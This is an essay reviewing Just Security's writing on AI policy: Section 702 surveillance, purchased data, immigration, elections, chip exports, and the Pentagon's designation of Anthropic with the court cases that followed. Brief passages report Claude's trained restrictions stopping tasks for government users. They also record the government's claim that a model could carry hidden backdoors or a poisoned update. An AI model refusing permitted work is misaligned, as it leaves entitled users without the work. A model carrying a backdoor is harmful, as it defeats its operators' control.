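In Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* (March 27, 2026), Ryan Goodman and Andrew Weissmann listed 37 questions for Congress to ask before the law's scheduled expiration on April 20, 2026. The Reiss Center on Law and Security promoted the article as a primer by two of its co-directors. Neither opposed the program, which they said had historically been indispensable. But they argued that circumstances had changed because the government was rapidly adding AI to its surveillance and courts had repeatedly found that the Trump administration violated Americans' rights to free speech and privacy. Many of their questions arose from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

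Their constitutional argument starts with location data. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that GPS tracking of someone's public movements reveals their "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations." A full record of someone's trips reveals far more than the single visit to a church or clinic that a passerby might see. The Supreme Court quoted her in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it ruled that the FBI needed a warrant for a suspect's past phone location records, even though a phone company had created them for its own business.

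Goodman and Weissmann then quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". They asked whether this raises the same constitutional concern as the location records.

The courts have not settled this. *Carpenter* concerned how the FBI obtained the records, and a government lawyer could argue that analyzing data the government already holds lawfully is not a new search, however good the software. But the Court protected location records because of what they reveal in combination, and AI makes many other kinds of data revealing in the same way. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended its reasoning to even short periods of location history, but that case also concerned data the government had forced a company to disclose.

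In the article, Goodman and Weissmann asked more concrete questions about OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The contract forbids "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, and they asked what "unconstrained" means. It also bars the system from being "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance. That might still allow collection that picks up Americans' information by accident, which is how the government describes what happens under Section 702. Another clause allows domestic law enforcement as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police. They asked how this fits with the ban on domestic surveillance, and whether information about "antifa" would count as foreign intelligence.

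Congress could get useful answers to these questions, because the Pentagon has already agreed to the wording and should be able to explain it. Officials are much less likely to answer some of the other questions in public, such as whether the administration has carried out warrantless surveillance on the president's authority alone.

Just Security also published *A Response to the Brennan Center’s “Myths and Facts” on Section 702* (2026), in which George Croner, a former National Security Agency (NSA) lawyer, argued for renewing the law without delay. He called the program America's most important source of foreign intelligence and said the country should never risk a lapse, least of all during a war. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, credits Section 702 with helping to foil terrorist plots, catch spies and document atrocities in Ukraine. The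 Washington Times (2026) reported that without Section 702, American companies would be unlikely to hand over foreigners' messages unless the government had a warrant.

Goodman and Weissmann could accept nearly all of this. The harder question is whether Congress should hold up the program's renewal to win changes, above all a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Supporters of the program oppose holding it up because they think a lapse would be dangerous, while reformers see the deadline as their best leverage.

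Congress let the law lapse, though AI had little to do with it. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that toughened criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide written statements for searches about Americans, according to ABC News (2026). The bill did not require warrants, and the Senate declined to take it up, The Washington Times reported. Congress instead extended the law to June 12. A compromise seemed possible until Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, according to Michigan Public (2026). Most Democrats then refused to vote for even a short extension, which failed 198 to 218, according to Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026).

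Surveillance continued anyway because existing court orders run until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). So Croner's warning about a lapse hasn't really been tested yet.

Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, but Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the party's senior members on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, told Sledge he had never felt so close to getting them.

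### Data the government buys

Agencies can buy much of the information they want about Americans without relying on Section 702. Phone apps collect users' locations and other details, which data brokers then sell. The government maintains that *Carpenter* applies when it compels a company to produce records, but not when it buys them. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel cited a 2020 report that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. In 2024, the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up.

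The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it had let staff search location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. Goodman and Weissmann wanted to know how often it had done so since.

Older software linked records through shared identifiers such as names and phone numbers, but a language model can recognize people from what they write and how they write it. Patel cited studies in which models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some people in redacted interviews. An analyst could also search by trait, for example by asking a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cited a *New York Times* story about the Anthropic dispute as evidence that the government wanted AI to analyze purchased data.

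Patel argued that companies' assurances about mass domestic surveillance mean little, because the Pentagon doesn't count buying data as surveillance. OpenAI's contract complicates this argument. According to the text that Goodman and Weissmann quoted, it prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through commercially acquired data, so OpenAI evidently saw the loophole. But the word "deliberate" weakens the prohibition.

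Patel's second article was about communications collected under Section 702 and under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that allows bulk collection abroad with no court involved. In one such program, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Patel argued that AI would weaken the rules that protect Americans whose messages end up in these collections:

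- Agencies are supposed to delete most information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that it serves an intelligence need. A model could draft such findings in huge numbers, and officials might sign them without much scrutiny.
- Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request. A model might work out the name from context and leave no record.
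- Under Section 702, special rules apply when an analyst searches for an American by name or email address, and the system records the search term. An analyst could instead ask a model who is organizing a protest, and get a name without typing one.

The point about searches is the most persuasive, because the rule assumes that analysts enter a search term, and a model doesn't need one. Still, an agency could log every question that analysts ask a model and every name in its answers, which might give auditors more information than they have today. Patel wanted Congress to make agencies show that the rules still work when agencies use these models. The government has disclosed so little that her article can describe what might go wrong but not how often it does.

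Patel also argued that language models are too unreliable for this work. Some of her evidence is old, including OpenAI's warning about a model from 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. Another of her objections applies however good models get. If a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack.

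### Immigration

Immigration officials use some of the same data and tools. ICE has used Palantir software to link government and commercial records. Patel noted that agencies may use some foreign intelligence to vet immigrants. An error could lead the government to deny someone immigration benefits on security grounds or put them on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

Patel had already written about one use of AI against immigrants in "U.S. AI-Driven 'Catch and Revoke' Initiative Threatens First Amendment Rights" (March 18, 2025). Under the initiative, the State Department reportedly used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could revoke their visas. This endangers free speech because a post that condemns Israel's war may use many of the same words as one that supports Hamas. Students who know that software is scanning their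 posts may also avoid the subject altogether.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, publishes an inventory of its AI systems under rules from the White House budget office. In "A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow" (January 2025), Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Spencer Reynolds were cautiously positive about the department's disclosures. Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford were much more critical on October 21, 2026. According to Just Security's summary, they found that DHS and ICE failed to meet "even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration".

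The department's internal oversight offices probably won't make up for this. Patel wrote in her comment on NSM-25 that the department's civil rights and privacy offices had consistently failed to check abuses, including religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. She noted in her review of Deeks's book that by July 2025 the administration was making sweeping cuts to oversight staff.

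Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist who studies border technology, made a similar complaint about Europe in "EU's AI Act Falls Short on Protecting Rights at Borders" (December 20, 2023). EU negotiators had agreed on the act earlier that month, and it entered into force in August 2024. The final law classes many asylum and border control systems as high-risk and requires safeguards such as testing and human oversight. But authorities register those systems in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see, so outsiders may find it harder to learn which systems a European border agency uses than which ones DHS uses, at least when DHS follows its own rules.

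### Elections

Just Security has published much less about AI in elections. Only four titles in its AI archive mention elections, and Lawrence Norden and David Evan Harris co-wrote two of those pieces. In February 2024, they and Mekela Panditharatne warned that several threats were converging to make disinformation a greater risk in that year's American elections. Norden and Harris published "The Second AI Election: Testing the Safeguards Before November" on September 18, 2026, less than two months before the midterms.

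The other two articles are about technology companies' promises. Allison Mollenkamp and Clara Apt began tracking those promises in March 2024, and in February 2025 Alexandra Reeve Givens wrote about how to improve the companies' voluntary accord on AI in elections. In October 2026 another article, which Just Security lists in its AI category, argued that foreign threats to American elections were maturing faster than the defenses against them.

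Even after an election, it is hard to tell whether such warnings were right. Researchers can count fake videos and trace who made them, but millions of people may watch a fake without changing their votes. A quiet election doesn't prove that the safeguards worked, since there may have been little to stop.

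## How have its authors judged US policy towards AI companies and China?

Congress has never passed a general law on AI, so presidents have made most federal AI policy, and each can undo the previous president's policies. Just Security's authors have mostly responded to two administrations that wanted nearly opposite things from AI companies.

### From Biden's order to Trump's plan

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government and gave new tasks to dozens of federal bodies. Two days later Justin Hendrix, who edits the website Tech Policy Press, wrote about the order's "sweeping mandate" for the Department of Homeland Security. The next spring, Melanie Geller and Julian Melendi wrote that a House meeting on "White House AI overreach" highlighted Congress's own inaction.

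President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, favored lighter regulation, faster construction of data centers and more exports of American AI. Joshua Geltzer, a former Biden White House lawyer, had previewed the plan for Just Security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment assessed it two days after its release. By June 2026, Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil were arguing that it was "not too late to fix" the administration's program for exporting AI.

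David Rubenstein, a law professor, has written most of the forum's articles on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Rubenstein argued that AI governance needs federalism instead. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The Action Plan then told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. Rubenstein published a constitutional analysis of that approach a week later, and in March 2026 he warned of an "AI preemption trap". Congress can override state laws by passing its own, but a president can't do so by publishing a plan, and agencies need authority from Congress to attach conditions to grants.

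### Chips and Chinese models

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. Matthew Mittelsteadt and Keegan McBride argued in September 2024 that competition rather than control was the key to winning the AI race. The Trump administration moved partly in that direction in August 2025, when it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Officials said sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

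In "Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology" (September 3, 2025), Janet Egan rejected the argument that chip sales would keep China dependent on the US. Later that month, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia had made for China, which supports her view. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China a much more powerful chip, the H200. A week later, Michael Schiffer wrote that Trump's chip strategy needed "recalibration".

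Much of this disagreement is about how soon China could supply itself without American chips. Export controls cost American companies sales and gain little time if China could soon make good chips itself, but if it would be short of chips for years, every sale adds to what Chinese companies can build.

Chinese models raise a separate problem, because many are free to download and American businesses already use them. In August 2026 Mark MacCarthy argued for regulating these models rather than banning them. Two weeks later Daniel Remler proposed a policy of "test, standardize, restrict". The two positions may be close, since a restriction can stop well short of a ban. For example, a rule for government networks or power plants would be far easier to enforce than one for every laptop. In March 2026 Joe Khawam argued for penalizing China for the distillation of American models, which means training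 a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Ben Vagle's October 2026 article compared fear of China's AI to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The comparison is a useful warning because the fear of Soviet missiles helped justify an arms build-up. But satellite photographs eventually showed how few missiles the Soviets had. Nobody can count AI capabilities that way, so overestimates or underestimates of China's AI could last longer.

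### What the law let the Pentagon do to Anthropic

The forum's most detailed work on an AI company concerns Anthropic, the maker of Claude. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two as well. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods needed for national defense.

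Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

In Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* (March 2, 2026), Tess Bridgeman compared that announcement with the statute she assumed Hegseth was relying on, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a covered system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. Bridgeman thought Anthropic was very unlikely to fit this definition, because the dispute was over contract terms and Hegseth planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

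Even a valid designation, she wrote, allows only three actions. The Pentagon can:

- exclude a company that fails a qualification standard for work on a covered system;
- exclude a company whose bid rates too poorly on supply chain risk;
- tell a contractor on a covered system not to use a particular subcontractor.

Covered systems are information systems used for intelligence, cryptology, command and control, weapons, and other work critical to military or intelligence missions. The statute excludes routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel software. A military human resources office could therefore keep using a designated company's products, and a contractor could use them for its own business.

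Bridgeman contrasted § 3252 with Section 889 of the 2019 defense act, which bars the government from doing business with any company that merely uses equipment from certain Chinese firms. She argued that Congress knew how to write a sweeping ban and had not written one in § 3252. Her argument was hard to answer because it didn't depend on Hegseth's motives.

### The constitutional argument and the government's reply

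Harold Koh, Bruce Swartz, Avi Gupta and Brady Worthington went much further in Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* (March 6, 2026). They said the designation, like Trump's earlier orders against law firms and universities, was a pretext for punishing a political enemy. They called the case "cut-and-dry", arguing that the government could decline Anthropic's terms but that the First Amendment barred it from punishing Anthropic for the views behind those terms or pressuring others to shun the company.

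Their second constitutional argument was more unusual. It relied on the ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that single someone out for punishment without a trial. Courts have usually applied the ban to legislatures, but Koh and his co-authors reasoned that if Congress and the president cannot punish someone this way together, the president cannot do it alone. The logic is appealing, but Anthropic had simpler claims, and a judge who accepted one of those would have little reason to rule on this one.

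Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the government's side in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that its models might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and said that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

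Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the case better than Michael did, arguing that a military that depends on a supplier needs to know the supplier will not keep control over lawful uses. That worry is reasonable whatever one thinks of Anthropic's motives, and it is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a possible saboteur.

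### What the courts accepted

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to its use go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the contractor ban and the government-wide ban but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. She made her decision final on August 27 in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic, as Bridgeman had argued. Lin also agreed with Bridgeman about the definition, finding that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company's open position on contract terms.

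The evidence for the designation was thin. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, although Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government's lawyers relied instead on the risk that the company might poison a future update, which many software suppliers could also do.

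Lin also accepted the First Amendment argument and a claim that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had barely argued it. The five claims she decided did not include attainder.

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas applied a broader definition. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a system. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation also troubled him. Lin had discounted similar evidence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into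 refusals, but it was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The company's chief executive had also told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

Different wording explains much of the split over the statutes, but not the split over free speech. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while Katsas thought it was reacting to a refused contract term. Trump's and Hegseth's posts, with insults such as "woke" and "arrogance", support Lin's view. But Hegseth had warned that refusing the term would lead to the designation, and it did, which supports Katsas's view. Koh and his co-authors were right that the argument could win, but it was not clear-cut.

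Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, written after the preliminary injunction, proposes three questions for courts that help in thinking about the split. Courts would ask whether an action is an operational judgment or a punishment, whether the consequence fits the stated risk, and whether the record supports the stated reason. Keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems looks like an operational judgment, while ordering contractors to shun Anthropic looks like a punishment. In both cases, the government would have a harder time showing that the record supports its stated reason.

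The exclusion under § 4713 still stands. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, criticized the ruling for leaving contractors less sure of what counts as a risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

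Some of the forum's writers took part in the case on Anthropic's side, so they were not neutral observers, though this does not make their arguments wrong. Geltzer was one of the company's lawyers. Ten days after their article appeared, Koh and Swartz worked on a brief for former national security officials who supported the company. Dean Ball, who had written for the forum about open-source AI, joined another brief supporting Anthropic.

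### The same day in *Lawfare*

*Lawfare*, the forum's closest counterpart, published an analysis on the same day as Bridgeman's article. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, agreed with her that Anthropic did not fit § 3252 and that the ban on contractors was illegal. They pointed out that the ban could have cut off the computing power Anthropic needs to operate, because its suppliers, Amazon and Google, are both large Pentagon contractors.

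The two articles did different jobs. Bridgeman explained one statute to people who needed to know what it allowed. Endrias and Rozenshtein planned a lawsuit. Section 3252 limits court review when the government restricts disclosure of its decision, and they found three ways around that:

- The limit does not protect actions that go beyond the statute.
- It does not clearly rule out constitutional claims.
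- Hegseth had published his reasons himself, so he could hardly claim a need for secrecy.

They also cited a 2021 case in which a judge blocked the Pentagon from labeling Luokung, a Chinese technology company, as tied to China's military. They conceded more to the government than Bridgeman did, accepting that a supplier able to restrict uses during a war could be a real weakness.

Their title was overconfident. They discussed the 2018 act, but as a slower route that required an interagency process and 30 days' notice, and they concluded that Hegseth had probably not used it. The route that survived was the one in section 4713 that lets the head of an agency act first in an urgent case and give notice later.

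Just Security and *Lawfare* draw on similar authors, and some write for both. Rozenshtein is a law professor who later filed his own brief for Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who analyzed the rehearing request for *Lawfare*, had co-written an article on the AI race for Just Security. The outlets differ more as institutions. Just Security is part of a law school, while the nonprofit Lawfare Institute publishes *Lawfare* and has long worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

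*Lawfare* also followed the case more closely as news. Parloff posted live from Lin's summary judgment hearing. After the appeals court ruled, Frazier (2026) faulted the judges in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Lawfare* was the better source for following the lawsuit, though Bridgeman's article is still the clearer guide to § 3252.

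### Who should oversee the most capable models?

The government took an interest in Anthropic's next model within weeks of calling the company a threat. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive talked with senior White House officials about working together. Lin cited those talks as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage.

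In January 2026, Teddy Nemeroff wrote that the era of AI-orchestrated hacking had begun. Less than two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Chinese state hackers used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign. In May, his "Too Dangerous to Deploy" discussed Mythos and what should come next. Hendrix followed on June 13 with "The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook". Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat had already written about the "governance gap" that Mythos exposed. In June she credited Trump with drawing "the right map" for AI oversight, but thought he had stopped short of following it.

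In the fall, the forum's writers turned to checks from outside the government. On September 15, Suzanne Nossel wrote about what independent oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, must get right. On October 22, Evelyn Aswad raised "some inconvenient questions" about independent evaluations. One such question for any evaluator is who controls access, because a company that decides what outsiders may test and publish can limit an honest evaluation without interfering with its findings.

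On October 30, Gabe Weil argued that liability could rein in rogue AI agents, but that current law falls short. Liability has an advantage over inspection because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for dangers no regulator has thought of. It works less well for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth.

The forum's accountability series starts from the same premise as Weil's work. Julie Owono, who opened the series, had argued in March that companies and governments alone could not be relied on to hold AI to account.

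On December 2, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argued in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should act decisively now rather than leave legislation to the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Congress could do so without preempting state laws, so their position need not conflict with Rubenstein's. It could also decide what limits a company may place on military use of its models, a question that the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed under laws written to prevent sabotage.
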